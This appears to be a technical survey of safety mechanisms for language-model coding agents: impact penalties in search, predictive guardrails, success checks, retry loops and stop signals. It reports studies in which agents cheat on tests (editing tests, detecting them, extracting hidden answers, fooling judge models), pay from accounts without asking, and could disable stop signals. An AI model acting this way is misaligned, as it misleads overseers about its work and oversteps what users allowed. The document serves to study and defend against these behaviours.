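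Williams and Nowicki (2026), in *GATS*, spell out the whole loop. Their planner first looks for an exact rule about what an action does. If there is none, it uses statistics from past runs, and if those are too thin, it asks a language model. Each source returns a predicted state $s'$ and a confidence $p$ between 0 and 1. The planner then gives the action the value

$$v = p\,V(s') - \lambda(1-p), \qquad V(s') = \frac{10}{d+1},$$

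where $d$ is the number of steps from $s'$ to the goal and $\lambda$ sets the price of uncertainty. $V$ is zero if the goal is out of reach. The average of these values is $Q(s,a)$. To decide what to examine next, the planner picks the action with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}.$$

$N(s)$ and $N(s,a)$ count how often the planner has examined the state and the action, so the second term favours actions it has examined less often. An unexamined action gets an infinite score. When the search budget runs out, the planner executes the action with the highest $Q$.

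GATS reached the goal in all 100 of its synthetic planning tasks, compared with 92% for LATS and 64% for a basic loop without search. The tasks came with exact rules for every action, so the results show how much search helps when the world model is correct. A coding agent with a shared database rarely has a correct world model.

An agent can also find out what a command does by running it. This avoids prediction errors, but the agent then has to undo the commands it decides against. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the agent's context, which a program can always roll back by cutting off text, from the state of the outside world, which it can roll back only in part. Trying every available action at least once is harmless in a simulation, but on the real database it would guarantee a deletion.

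### Where the corrections would go

An impact penalty should apply to the predicted states. To use attainable utility preservation during a search, the program adds a branch in which the agent only asks the user, and the evaluator rates the auxiliary goals both in that branch and after deletion. The earlier penalty of 15 then lowers deletion's value from 10 to −5 before the agent executes any action.

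The program has to subtract the penalty at the node where the damage occurs, before it passes the values up the tree. Opening an administrator's connection to the database changes nothing by itself, so a verifier that penalized only the proposed command would subtract nothing. But if the best continuation without the penalty is to delete the database, opening the connection takes on deletion's value of 10. The penalty lowers deletion's value to −5, so repairing the function becomes the best continuation at 6, and the value of opening the connection also falls to 6.

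The designer also has to decide how often to measure impact along a branch. If the program measures only the last predicted state, a plan that deletes the database and restores a copy two steps later incurs no penalty. If the program measures after every step and adds up the results, it penalizes the same plan for the deletion, even though the plan later reverses it. Measuring only at the end misses the loss of any new work colleagues save in the meantime, unless the world model predicts that work.

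An indifference correction should be added to the value of the branches in which somebody stops the agent. In the earlier stop-signal example, the node after "repair" splits into a finished branch worth 7 and a stopped branch worth 0. Adding 7 to the stopped branch makes the two equal, so disabling the signal doesn't raise a plan's value.

The indifference correction is easier to calculate with search than with a critic, because the program can expand the same state again with the stop removed instead of extrapolating from other states. The correction still has its known weakness with subagents.

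The best-of-$n$ bound can also apply to lookahead search. If the program executes one of five first commands sampled from the language model, the factor of five holds for that decision, however deep the search tree goes. GATS does not have this bound because it examines every available action, including ones that a language model would almost never propose.

The table compares what the two corrections need with what GATS contains.

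| Correction | What must exist | What GATS contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impact penalty | A baseline action and a prediction of what follows it | The available actions, none of them marked as a baseline |
| Impact penalty | A value for each auxiliary goal in each predicted state | One value, the distance to the task's goal |
| Impact penalty | Predictions of effects outside the task | The effects that a rule, the past runs or a language model supplies |
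| Indifference payment | A stop event with a probability | Only changes that the agent's own actions cause |
| Indifference payment | The value of carrying on and the value of stopping well | The value of carrying on |

Lookahead search gives an agent no incentive to resist being stopped if its world model never predicts a stop. The incentive appears once someone improves the world model to predict what users will do. The survey by Li and colleagues already includes models of users' preferences and intentions among text world models.

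### When the prediction leaves out the damage

Leaving a side effect out of the simulation is more dangerous than leaving out a stop. A text world model usually predicts what the agent will see next. After a deletion, a database tool may print only a line of confirmation, and the model can predict that line perfectly without predicting that a colleague has lost work. Li and colleagues cite a study in which models predicted the next state with about 99% accuracy in two structured text environments, but that figure covers only what the environments' own descriptions include. Small errors also add up. If each step is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, a 30-step simulation is right throughout in only about 74% of cases.

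Suppose the predicted state after a deletion shows a passing test and no damage. The impact penalty is then 0 and deletion keeps its score of 10, while repairing the function still has a penalty of 1 and scores 6. Raising the penalty's weight widens this gap, because it lowers the repair's score and leaves deletion at 10.

GATS's penalty for uncertainty wouldn't catch the error either. When the planner relies on statistics, it predicts an action's most frequent result, and its confidence reaches 1 after ten observations. Suppose a clean-up script usually removes only stale records but deletes a colleague's draft in one run out of twenty. After ten runs, the planner will probably predict the harmless result with a confidence of 1, so the penalty won't apply.

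World models can also be biased toward good outcomes. Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *WebWorld*, trained a simulator of websites on more than a million recorded sequences of actions. They report that it tends to produce overly optimistic results that suit whatever the agent has just done. An evaluator would see a successful purchase more often than an error message, which could weaken a penalty that depends on the simulator predicting bad results.

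Some developers use a world model only to check the next action. *SafePred* (2026) describes such a guardrail for agents that operate a computer. The guardrail predicts short-term and long-term risks before the agent acts. Its developers found that the model's reasoning and the written safety policy limit how well it works.

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined whether such predictions cause the gains in safety. In their strictest setting, a world model forecasts the consequences of each action, and a gate blocks risky actions and sends them back for revision. The table shows results on a set of digital workflows, where the safety score measures how well an agent keeps to limits on tools, data and information flow. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

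| Agent | Safety, no predictions | Safety, with gate | Completion, no predictions | Completion, with gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

The gate improved safety for all four agents on these workflows but multiplied token use by about 6.3. On simulated household tasks, the share of runs confirmed both safe and successful rose for Gemini and fell for the other three agents.

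Zhao and colleagues then corrupted the predictions for Qwen3.5-27B. Replacing them with irrelevant text raised the safety score by another 3.5 points and lowered completion by 10.5. Inverting them brought safety to 90.1 and completion down to 13.7. Some of the safety gain therefore seems to come from interrupting the agent, regardless of what is predicted, since an agent that does little breaks few rules.

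Running each candidate action in a sandbox and using the real result didn't solve the problem. Safety was 84.7 and completion 78.3, both slightly below the scores with ordinary predictions. The sandbox checked one action at a time, and the agent still broke rules later in the run. Several models also missed many more risky actions when they predicted more than one step ahead, although their overall accuracy held up because most actions are safe. A penalty deep in a search tree depends on these longer-range predictions.

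### A penalty that learns from losses

Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO) is the nearest working case of an impact penalty in a language-model agent. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, start from attainable utility preservation but replace the auxiliary action values with scores from overseers, which can be smaller language models. The program chooses the action with the highest

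$$U(s,a) - \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0) \right|,$$

where $U$ is the main agent's own score, $q_i$ is the score from overseer $i$, and $a_0$ is a cautious baseline such as asking the user. CCO doesn't search ahead. In a planner, $U$ could be the value that the tree passes up to each command.

Nobody has to choose $\lambda$ in advance. After each action the program observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

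$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the loss rate the designer will accept and $\eta$ is a step size. A loss above $\alpha$ makes the agent more cautious, and a safe action makes it slightly less cautious.

In the coding example, suppose the agent faces the same kind of choice repeatedly, the overseers' summed differences equal the earlier impact penalties (15 for deletion, 4 for editing the test, 1 for the repair), and deletions and edited tests each count as a loss of 1. Let $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.1$, and start with $\lambda = 0$. On the first task the agent deletes the database. The weight $\lambda$ rises to 0.099, which is just enough to rule out deletion, so the agent edits the test on the next six tasks. By then the weight is 0.693, and the agent repairs the function. Each repair lowers the weight by 0.001, and after 27 repairs the agent edits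 a test again. From then on it edits one test in every hundred tasks, which is the accepted rate.

Overman and Bayati prove a bound on the average loss after $n$ actions:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \ell_t \le \alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{n}.$$

The agent always chooses the baseline when the weight is above $\bar\lambda$, which is 3 in the coding example. The proof requires a baseline that never causes a loss and overseers whose scores distinguish every other action from it. It assumes no pattern in the situations, so the bound holds even if an adversary picks them. In the example, the bound allows an average loss of 32% over the first 100 tasks and 1.3% over the first 10,000. The actual average losses are 8% and 1.07%.

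The main test outside coding used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which players can get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about five options at each step, and five overseers based on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps in one game.

| Rule | Violations | Reward |
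| --- | --- | --- |
| Always take the baseline | 0.0% | 35.0 |
| CCO, target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| CCO, target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| CCO, target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

At a target of 10%, CCO halved the violations. The reward fell from 54.0 to 49.0, a difference smaller than the reported spread of either figure. These results are stronger evidence for the method than the theorem is. If $\bar\lambda$ were 1 in this game, the theorem would guarantee only 21% over 100 steps, barely better than using no penalty.

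The set-up also gave CCO an advantage that a coding agent wouldn't have. Further calls to Sonnet 4.5 counted the violations, and the baseline CCO fell back on at each step was the option with the fewest. The same count measured the losses, so the fallback was safe by that measure. In a coding experiment, weaker models' scores also kept the share of deliberately flawed patches near the chosen target, but somewhat reduced the number of tasks solved.

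CCO penalizes differences in overseers' judgements and does not predict changes in the world. If every overseer gives deletion the same score as the baseline of asking the user, deletion carries no penalty, however much work it destroys. If an overseer thinks a repair is much better than asking, the repair is penalized for that difference. CCO can therefore be used where nobody can write down the state of the world, but its penalty depends on how well the overseers judge actions. If they barely distinguish a harmful action from the baseline, the penalty weight must be very high to have any effect, and a weight that high may also rule out useful work.

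The method depends on somebody noticing the losses. Overman and Bayati show that random errors and limited delays in the reports loosen the bound only a little. But it may be months before a colleague notices that a file was deleted, and a loss that nobody reports counts as a success and lowers the weight. Overman and Bayati also warn that CCO controls a long-run rate and is less suited to very rare catastrophes. In the coding example, the agent had to destroy one database before the penalty was high enough to protect the next.

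### Whether impact measures can leave gridworlds

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, argues that existing impact measures work only in fairly simple environments such as gridworlds, where an agent moves between squares on a small simulated board. These measures require an observable state, but an agent on the open internet can observe only a small part of what it affects. Osogami would instead limit how many steps an agent may take on its own, since a program can always observe the agent's actions.

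CCO avoids this requirement by using judgements. Another way to avoid it is to describe in advance what each tool does. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's provider mark it as, for example, read-only or destructive. These hints are advisory, and a careless provider can get them wrong.

*Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) uses more detailed declarations. Each tool in its test environment is declared as pure (it only calculates), read, write or destructive, along with the resources it reads and changes. Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipients have read it. A program can use these declarations to check whether an agent asked before every destructive call, without a model to judge the run. The researchers also trained small models to ask first. The models learned to do this with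 the training tools but only partly carried it over to unfamiliar ones, which is an argument for keeping the declarations where the scaffold can read them.

*POLAR* (2026) turns such information into a number by searching for actions that would undo a proposed call. In simplified form, a call scores 1 if it has an exact inverse, 1 minus the share lost if it can only be compensated for, and 0 if it has an irreversible or external effect. POLAR blocks calls that score below a threshold, but a planner could also subtract a penalty proportional to 1 minus the score.

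Suppose the penalty is 10 points for a reversibility score of 0 and falls linearly to 0 points for a score of 1. If a nightly backup covers 60% of what matters in the database, deletion scores 0.6 and its value falls from 10 to 6. Without a backup, its value falls to 0. Both values are below the repair's, which stays at 7 because the repair is easy to undo. But editing the test is just as easy to undo and keeps its value of 9, so the agent edits the test, because the penalty reduces the value of actions that do lasting damage but doesn't detect cheating.

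The labels already cover real software, though their accuracy is uncertain. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 tools from 20 MCP servers into five classes, from no lasting effect to irreversible. For 481 of these tools, the labels could be compared with the providers' own hints. They disagreed for 118, and in 33 of those cases the hints implied a less serious class. Neither the labels nor the hints are a reliable standard. Waghmare and Sufi drafted the labels with AI assistance. When one of them reviewed 148 tools, also with AI assistance, only 75 ratings matched the draft, while 67 were more serious and 6 were less serious.

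The effect of a call can also depend on what came before it. Sending a message is riskier after the agent has read private data, so the system raises the class of such calls unless the destination is on an approved list. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs in which an attacker had planted instructions for the agent. This rule would have required approval in all 29 successful attacks that they could trace to one action, while requiring approval before every write would have caught 18. The gain came entirely from treating visits to web pages as possible leaks. Across 1,209 ordinary runs, the rule added only nine approval requests.

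Their recovery experiments bear on the choice of baseline. In one, an agent created a table in a database, somebody else added a row, and the agent undid its work by dropping the table, which also deleted the new row. An impact measure detects no change if it compares the result with the starting point or with a world in which the agent never acted, because the table and row are absent from all three. It detects the loss only if it compares dropping the table with doing nothing from that step on. Attainable utility preservation makes this comparison, which requires a fresh baseline branch at every step in a search tree.

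Osogami's objection therefore holds for measures that need the full state of the world or exact values for auxiliary goals, but it doesn't rule out coarser penalties. Declared tool effects and overseers' scores can both be used outside gridworlds today, but they measure something narrower than impact. A tool's label gives the kind of effect but not its size, so deleting one row can fall into the same class as deleting the whole database. Waghmare and Sufi say that reversibility can't replace a judgement of severity.

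### How much search decides today

Even a good penalty does little if agents rarely search. Xiao and colleagues tested lookahead on MiniWob, a set of short browser tasks. The agent proposed a few actions, the world model simulated each one, and a value model picked the best.

| World model | Value model | Method | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | No lookahead | 64.3 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Scores one state at a time | 63.8 |
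| GPT-5 | GPT-4o | Compares states in pairs | 64.5 |
| WebWorld | GPT-4o | Compares states in pairs | 65.5 |
| WebWorld | GPT-4o | Monte Carlo tree search | 65.4 |
| WebWorld | GPT-5 | Compares states in pairs | 67.5 |

The best combination gained 3.2 points. Every other gain was smaller than the 1.9-point standard error the researchers report for GPT-4o without search. Training on simulated runs helped more, raising the success rate of an 8-billion-parameter model by 9.9 points on a version of the same benchmark and by 10.9 on WebArena, a set of longer web tasks. Xiao and colleagues conclude that world models are more valuable for generating training data than for search.

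They also tried searching only when the agent was uncertain about its next action, which gave a reward of 65.5, the same as searching every time with the same models. A developer who wants to save computation would choose this option. But an impact penalty in the search tree would then apply only to uncertain decisions, so it would not affect an agent that was confident about deleting the database.

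Most coding agents don't search in this sense. Rombaut (2026) read the code of 13 open-source coding agents for *Inside the Scaffold* and found that seven mainly run the basic sequential loop and two explore trees. Of those two, Moatless Tools runs a full Monte Carlo tree search and passes rewards back up the tree, so a penalty could attach to those rewards, while DARS-Agent has a language model choose between branches. The sample leaves out agents without public source code, such as Claude Code. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) reports that OpenCode and Codex CLI use the same loop.

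An agent can also search a tree without scoring the points in it. In *TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the agent saves its progress at various points, each with a snapshot of the code and a short summary. The same language model later reads all the summaries, picks a point to return to and writes an instruction for what to do there. The scaffold only saves and restores these points. Li and colleagues deliberately don't score them, because a point's usefulness changes as other branches turn up new evidence. After training, a 9-billion-parameter model resolved 54.9% of SWE-bench Verified tasks this way, compared with 43.3% for a rival method that started from the same model.

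This agent proposes, compares, backtracks and chooses without computing a numerical score from which a designer could subtract a penalty, so corrections have to go into training instead. For research tasks, the TreeFlex developers lowered the training reward of any turn in which the agent strayed from its instruction. They could penalize a deletion in the same way, though, as with other training, what the agent learns may not carry over to new situations.

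It is even harder to intervene in an ordinary agent's planning from outside the model. Before issuing a command, a reasoning model may write that deleting the database would pass the test but might destroy a colleague's work, and choose a repair instead. Like lookahead search, this reasoning includes candidate actions, predicted effects and a choice. But the model compares the actions as it generates text, and the scaffold receives only the chosen command.

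A model that is offered an outside forecast still makes the decision itself. When Zhao and colleagues made the world model an optional tool, agents consulted it in only 25% to 47% of the digital workflows. Agents that did consult it usually changed their action, but the change made the action safer in at most 20% of cases. In some runs, the agent had already prepared a command and treated a forecast of zero risk as permission to go ahead without checking further.

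A scaffold can make part of the comparison explicit. It can require the model to submit three alternatives and a cautious fallback, use a separate world model to predict their results, and subtract a penalty from each option's score before choosing. But the penalty affects only the choice among the submitted options, which the model selected earlier in its reasoning. If the model has already decided to delete the database, it can submit three ways to delete it, and the penalty can then help only by leading the scaffold to choose the fallback.

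## Success checks and stopping rules in the scaffold

An agent that never searches ahead still needs a rule for when to stop. In the simplest loop, the run ends when the model returns a message instead of a command. Several products now add a success check, in which a program or a model inspects the work and the scaffold makes the agent try again if the work fails.

### How current products end a run

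Anthropic's *Define outcomes* describes the success check in Managed Agents, a service for developers. The user writes a rubric, a list of criteria for the finished work. After the agent produces a version, a second model, the grader, scores it against each criterion. The grader works in a separate context so that the agent's reasoning doesn't influence it. If the work fails a criterion, the scaffold passes the grader's explanation back to the agent, which revises the work.

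Claude Code has a lighter version, the `/goal` command. Each time the agent would hand control back to the user, a small model reads the user's condition and the conversation so far. If it judges that the condition isn't met yet, its reason becomes guidance for the next stretch of work. Anthropic warns that the small model doesn't run commands or open files, so it can judge only what the agent's output shows. Users who want a firmer check can have the scaffold run a script instead.

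In Codex, the agent checks its own work. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* explains that the model may mark a goal complete only after comparing it with evidence such as test results. Willison (2026) notes in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* that OpenAI seems to have built the goal feature mainly from prompts that the scaffold adds at the end of a turn.

| What ends the run | Managed Agents | Claude Code `/goal` | Codex |
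| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success | The grader finds the rubric satisfied | A small model finds the condition met | The agent marks the goal complete |
| A limit | 3 rounds by default, 20 at most | An optional clause such as "stop after 20 turns" | A budget |
| No way forward | The rubric doesn't fit the work | The small model judges the condition impossible | The agent reports what is blocking it |
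| A person | Interrupts the session | Clears the goal or interrupts | Pauses or clears the goal |

Managed Agents has the stronger limit, a fixed maximum number of rounds. In Claude Code, the agent reports how many turns it has used, and the small model judges from the conversation whether the limit has been reached. This limit therefore depends on both models reading text correctly.

According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, Codex uses the goal text as both the starting prompt and the completion criteria. A loosely worded goal therefore leaves the same loophole in both. If the user writes "Make the failing test pass", the agent can follow the prompt and meet the criteria by editing the test.

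### Why pass or fail looks like a safe goal

A pass/fail check gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so it has what Armstrong and Levinstein wanted in a task score, an upper limit that isn't too hard to reach. After a pass, the coding agent can't raise its score by fixing further tests or renting more servers, and the scaffold stops calling the model.

Before a pass, a maximizing agent would still choose whatever makes one most likely, which in the first example means editing the test (0.99) instead of repairing the function (0.80). It would also have a reason to raise the probability from 0.99 to 0.999, for instance by disabling the stop signal, because an upper limit on the score doesn't limit how much effort is worthwhile to make a pass more certain.

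The scaffold in these products does not calculate such probabilities. It accepts or rejects finished attempts. If there is only one attempt, the check has nothing to select between and only shows the user how the run went. If the scaffold can retry, it discards failed attempts and keeps the first one that passes, so the check functions as an objective.

### What retrying selects

Suppose a repair is hard. Each attempt passes properly 5% of the time and passes by exploiting the check, say by editing the test, 2% of the time. Let $e$ be the 2% and $P$ the total chance of a pass, 7%. If the attempts are independent, the chance that a run of up to $n$ attempts ends in an exploit is

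$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} (1-P)^{k-1} e = e \cdot \frac{1-(1-P)^n}{P}.$$

| Attempts allowed | Passed properly | Passed by exploiting the check | Never passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.0% | 2.0% | 93.0% |
| 3 | 14.0% | 5.6% | 80.4% |
| 20 | 54.7% | 21.9% | 23.4% |
| No limit | 71.4% | 28.6% | 0% |

With 20 attempts, 77% of runs pass the success check, but 22% of all runs pass by exploiting it. A user who sees only the passes can't tell that two in seven of them are worthless.

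The fraction in the formula is the factor by which retrying multiplies the probability of the exploit. It never exceeds $n$, as with best-of-$n$ sampling, or $1/P$, which is 14.3 here. With no limit on attempts, the loop is a quantilizer with $q = P$, where every passing attempt has the same score. As with pass/fail training, the limit of $1/P$ protects less on harder tasks. If nobody can repair the function properly, 20 attempts produce an exploit in 33% of runs, and an unlimited loop always ends in one.

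In real loops, the agent also receives feedback on what went wrong, so the attempts aren't independent. Suppose the agent becomes more willing to cut corners after five failures, and its chance of exploiting the check rises from 2% to 10% per attempt. Then 94% of runs pass within 20 attempts, which looks like an improvement, but 51% of runs pass by exploitation and only 43% pass properly. A run is more than 25 times as likely to pass by exploitation as the first attempt alone. This increase can exceed a factor of 20 because the later attempts come from a different distribution.

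### Optimization without training

Pan (2026), in *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, studied this effect under the name in-context reward hacking. Let $R$ measure the stated goal and $S$ a harmful side effect that the goal leaves out. A run that passes through the situations $w_0, \dots, w_n$ counts as in-context reward hacking if

$$R(w_n) > R(w_0) \quad \text{and} \quad S(w_n) > S(w_0).$$

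The model's weights stay fixed throughout. Only the text in front of the model changes, as its earlier outputs and their results accumulate.

The experiments date from 2024 and used models now several generations old. In one, GPT-4 wrote tweets about news stories. Another model judged whether each new tweet was more engaging than the last, and the more engaging one went into the next prompt. Engagement rose over the rounds, and so did toxicity. An instruction to avoid toxic language reduced the increase but didn't remove it. Among three Claude 3 models, the problem was worse in larger models.

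A second set of experiments comes closer to a coding agent's work. The agents worked on 144 tasks with simulated tools, and the simulator sometimes returned an error. One agent had to send somebody $332 but found too little money in the account. It tried to add funds, which also failed. It then listed the user's other accounts and paid from one of them without asking, although the error messages had only ruled out its previous approaches and had not suggested this one.

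Pan had GPT-4 rate how seriously the agents broke the user's constraints, and the violations tended to get worse after each error. The errors themselves seem to be a cause, because GPT-3.5 committed more violations when Pan raised the probability of errors on the same 144 tasks. Without that comparison, the trend could be explained by risky steps, like payments, coming late in a task. The evidence that feedback helped agents finish tasks is weaker, because Pan measured helpfulness as a running total that could never fall.

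A loop can optimize even if nothing in it computes a utility. Such a loop has no stored score to correct, but a designer can change the number of rounds and the feedback, for example by having the scaffold report deleted files along with failed tests.

### How often agents exploit the check

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured exploitation directly with the impossible tests that Hudson later borrowed. They took coding tasks from two existing benchmarks and had a model alter the tests to contradict the written specification. In the "one-off" version, a single expected value is wrong. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require two incompatible results. They told agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any agent that passes has cheated.

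GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting versions of 349 SWE-bench tasks, which involve repairs to real software. It cheated on only 2.9% of short programming puzzles with one wrong value. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected answer, or that counted the test's calls to a function and changed the answer on the second call. GPT-5 once created a type of value that counts as equal to any text, so that two contradictory comparisons both succeeded.

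These rates come from tasks with no proper solution, the case in which the 5% has dropped to zero, so they don't carry over to ordinary work, where a proper solution usually exists. They do show how readily a model turns to the exploit. Zhong and colleagues found no sign that difficulty causes this. Models cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones, perhaps because finding a shortcut in a complicated program is also hard.

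The experiments also tested the retry loop. Averaged over all models, letting agents submit several times with feedback raised the pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%. It also raised cheating from 33% to 38% on the conflicting tasks, where the tests were unsound.

The behaviour has persisted in newer models. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions so that the feedback would reveal what the hidden tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

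| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drops the cheating attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR considers none of these figures robust, but they show how much a result can depend on what the check accepts. The same attempts give a horizon at least 23 times longer if every pass counts, however the model got it. A scaffold that only runs the tests also counts every pass.

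METR adds that prompts and task wording can influence how much a model cheats, and ImpossibleBench supports this. On the conflicting puzzles, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under looser instructions to 1% under the strictest. On the longer SWE-bench tasks, a similar change reduced it only from 66% to 54%.

### What a check can carry

The simplest addition is a limit on attempts. In the earlier example, cutting the limit from 20 to 3 lowers exploited passes from 22% to 5.6%, but it lowers proper passes by the same factor, so two in seven passes are still exploits. A limit helps more if exploits become common only after repeated failure, because it then removes the attempts with the highest ratio of exploits to proper passes.

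A veto on changes outside the task can improve the ratio. It is also the form that an impact penalty takes in a check, because the scaffold compares one finished attempt with a threshold $T$ and not with other attempts. If a pass scores 1, the scaffold accepts a passing attempt when

$$1 - \mu R \ge T, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad R \le \frac{1-T}{\mu}.$$

With $T = 0.5$ and $\mu = 0.1$, any impact up to 5 passes and anything higher fails. Using the earlier penalties, this blocks deleting the database (15) but accepts an edited test (4). To block the edited test too, the designer has to lower the limit below 4 or add a rule about test files.

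Such rules are easy to write for files. Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only, which worked well against Claude Opus 4.1 because Claude models cheated mostly by editing tests. It didn't prevent other ways of cheating, which GPT-5 and o3 used often. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to near zero but made the agents worse at the original tasks.

A judge model could look for the remaining exploits. When Zhong and colleagues had Claude models read records of successful cheating, the judges caught 86% to 89% on the puzzles but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. In one run that fooled a judge, the agent said its code preserved "backward compatibility", although the task was to replace the old behaviour. In the 20-attempt example, a judge that catches 60% of exploits and sends the agent back to work would reduce exploited passes from 22% to about 10%. A judge that catches 90% would reduce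 them to 2.5%, still more than the 2% from a single attempt with no judge. An agent that learns why the judge rejected its work may also get better at justifying its exploits.

Rejecting the final result does not undo what the agent did during the run. A run in the example makes about 11 attempts on average. If each attempt has a 1% chance of deleting the shared database, the run has up to an 11% chance of losing it, regardless of which result the check accepts. Here too, the agent needs a copy of the database to work on.

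A scaffold can also offer the agent a proper way to give up. ImpossibleBench told agents that they could submit a phrase asking for human intervention if the task contained an error, which ended the run at once. This worked well for OpenAI's models. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Performance on the original tasks dropped only slightly, so the models weren't just giving up everywhere. Claude Code's "impossible" verdict and the blocked condition that OpenAI recommends writing into a goal serve a similar purpose.

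Developers who train on the results have to choose a score for runs that end with the agent asking for help. If these runs score 0, like failures, the agent learns to exploit the check instead. If they score 1, the agent can get full marks by asking for help on every task. This is the old problem of giving an agent a fixed reward for shutting down.

### Stopping the program and making the agent indifferent

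A person can stop the scaffold by pressing Ctrl+C in a terminal. Nothing calls the model again after that, so the stop doesn't depend on the model's output or require a change to any objective. A stop request written into the prompt is weaker because the model can continue the task anyway.

The outside stop has gaps, though. It acts on the program, so an agent with enough access could tamper with the stop beforehand, and a process the agent started on another machine may keep running. Closing a Claude Code session doesn't cancel its goal either. According to Anthropic, an unfinished goal becomes active again when the user resumes the session, with its turn count reset, unless the user cleared it.

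Indifference is supposed to deal with the tampering. Orseau and Armstrong proposed a version called safe interruptibility in 2016. As Hudson summarizes it, they leave the reward unchanged and define a policy that pursues the original goal until a stop signal arrives, then shuts down. The approach requires that neither the agent nor the stop signal be part of the world the agent reasons about. A coding agent that can list running processes and read its scaffold's settings doesn't meet that condition.

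Developers can still build some indifference to interruption into a success check during training. Suppose the agent passes 80% of uninterrupted runs, and users interrupt 30% of runs unless the agent has disabled the stop signal. If interrupted runs count as failures, an agent that leaves the signal alone passes 56% of the time and one that disables it passes 80%, so training favours disabling it. If developers drop interrupted runs from the data, both pass 80% of the remaining runs and training favours neither. Managed Agents already records "interrupted" and "failed" as different results, so developers could make this distinction.

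Dropping those runs also means that if a user stopped the agent because it was about to delete the database, the agent never learns that this was a mistake. Developers could instead drop only the runs that they stop at random, and penalize the behaviour that made a user step in.

Hudson distinguishes corrigible goals from interruptible ones. With a corrigible goal, the agent's best action doesn't depend on whether the goal would survive an update. If the goal is also interruptible, the chance that someone will cut an action short doesn't change which action is best either. Interruptibility has a drawback. Suppose the coding agent can convert the old records in one long command or, more slowly, in small batches that each leave the database usable. If its goal is interruptible, the chance of being stopped gives it no reason to choose the batches. A designer who wants the work to be safe to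 interrupt therefore has to reward keeping the database usable at every point, whether or not anyone stops the agent.

### Aiming at a target level

A pass/fail check accepts anything above a line. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, designed an agent that aims for a set of acceptable results, called an aspiration set. For instance, a user might want 10 pieces of fruit, in any mix of oranges and apples, for at most €1 each. If $o$ and $a$ are the numbers of each fruit and $c$ is the total cost, the set is

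$$\{(o,a,c) : o, a \ge 0,\; c \le o + a = 10\}.$$

The agent gains nothing from an eleventh orange. Its planner first works out which expected totals it can reach from each situation. It then picks probabilities for its actions so that the expected totals fall inside the target set. After acting, it observes the result and updates the target for the remaining steps. Dima and colleagues prove that the expected totals end up in the target set if some policy can get them there.

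Suppose the coding agent's target is a 75% chance of passing. With the numbers from the first example, it can hit the target by repairing the function three times in four and asking the user otherwise, or by editing the test 38% of the time and asking the user the rest of the time. The target alone therefore doesn't prevent cheating, but it leaves the agent a choice that a maximizer wouldn't have. Dima and colleagues use that freedom to apply separate safety criteria.

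The user could also add the number of edited tests as a second quantity and require its expected total to be zero. Because the guarantee applies to averages, a limit of 0.01 would allow the agent to edit one test in every hundred runs.

Unlike a quantilizer, an aspiration-based planner doesn't need a trusted distribution of actions. It needs a complete model with a finite number of situations and the probability of every transition between them, and few coding agents have anything like that.

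A scaffold can borrow one part of the idea by limiting how good a result its check accepts. One of OpenAI's example goals is to bring a shop's checkout time below 120 milliseconds. Suppose the time starts at 180 milliseconds and the agent reports 2. The ordinary check accepts this, although the most likely explanation is that the agent has broken the benchmark. A check that accepts only times between 60 and 120 milliseconds would send the result to a person. In Codex, however, the goal text also serves as the agent's instructions, so an agent willing to fake a result of 2 could read the range and fake 100. The limit would have to be in a separate check that the agent can't read.
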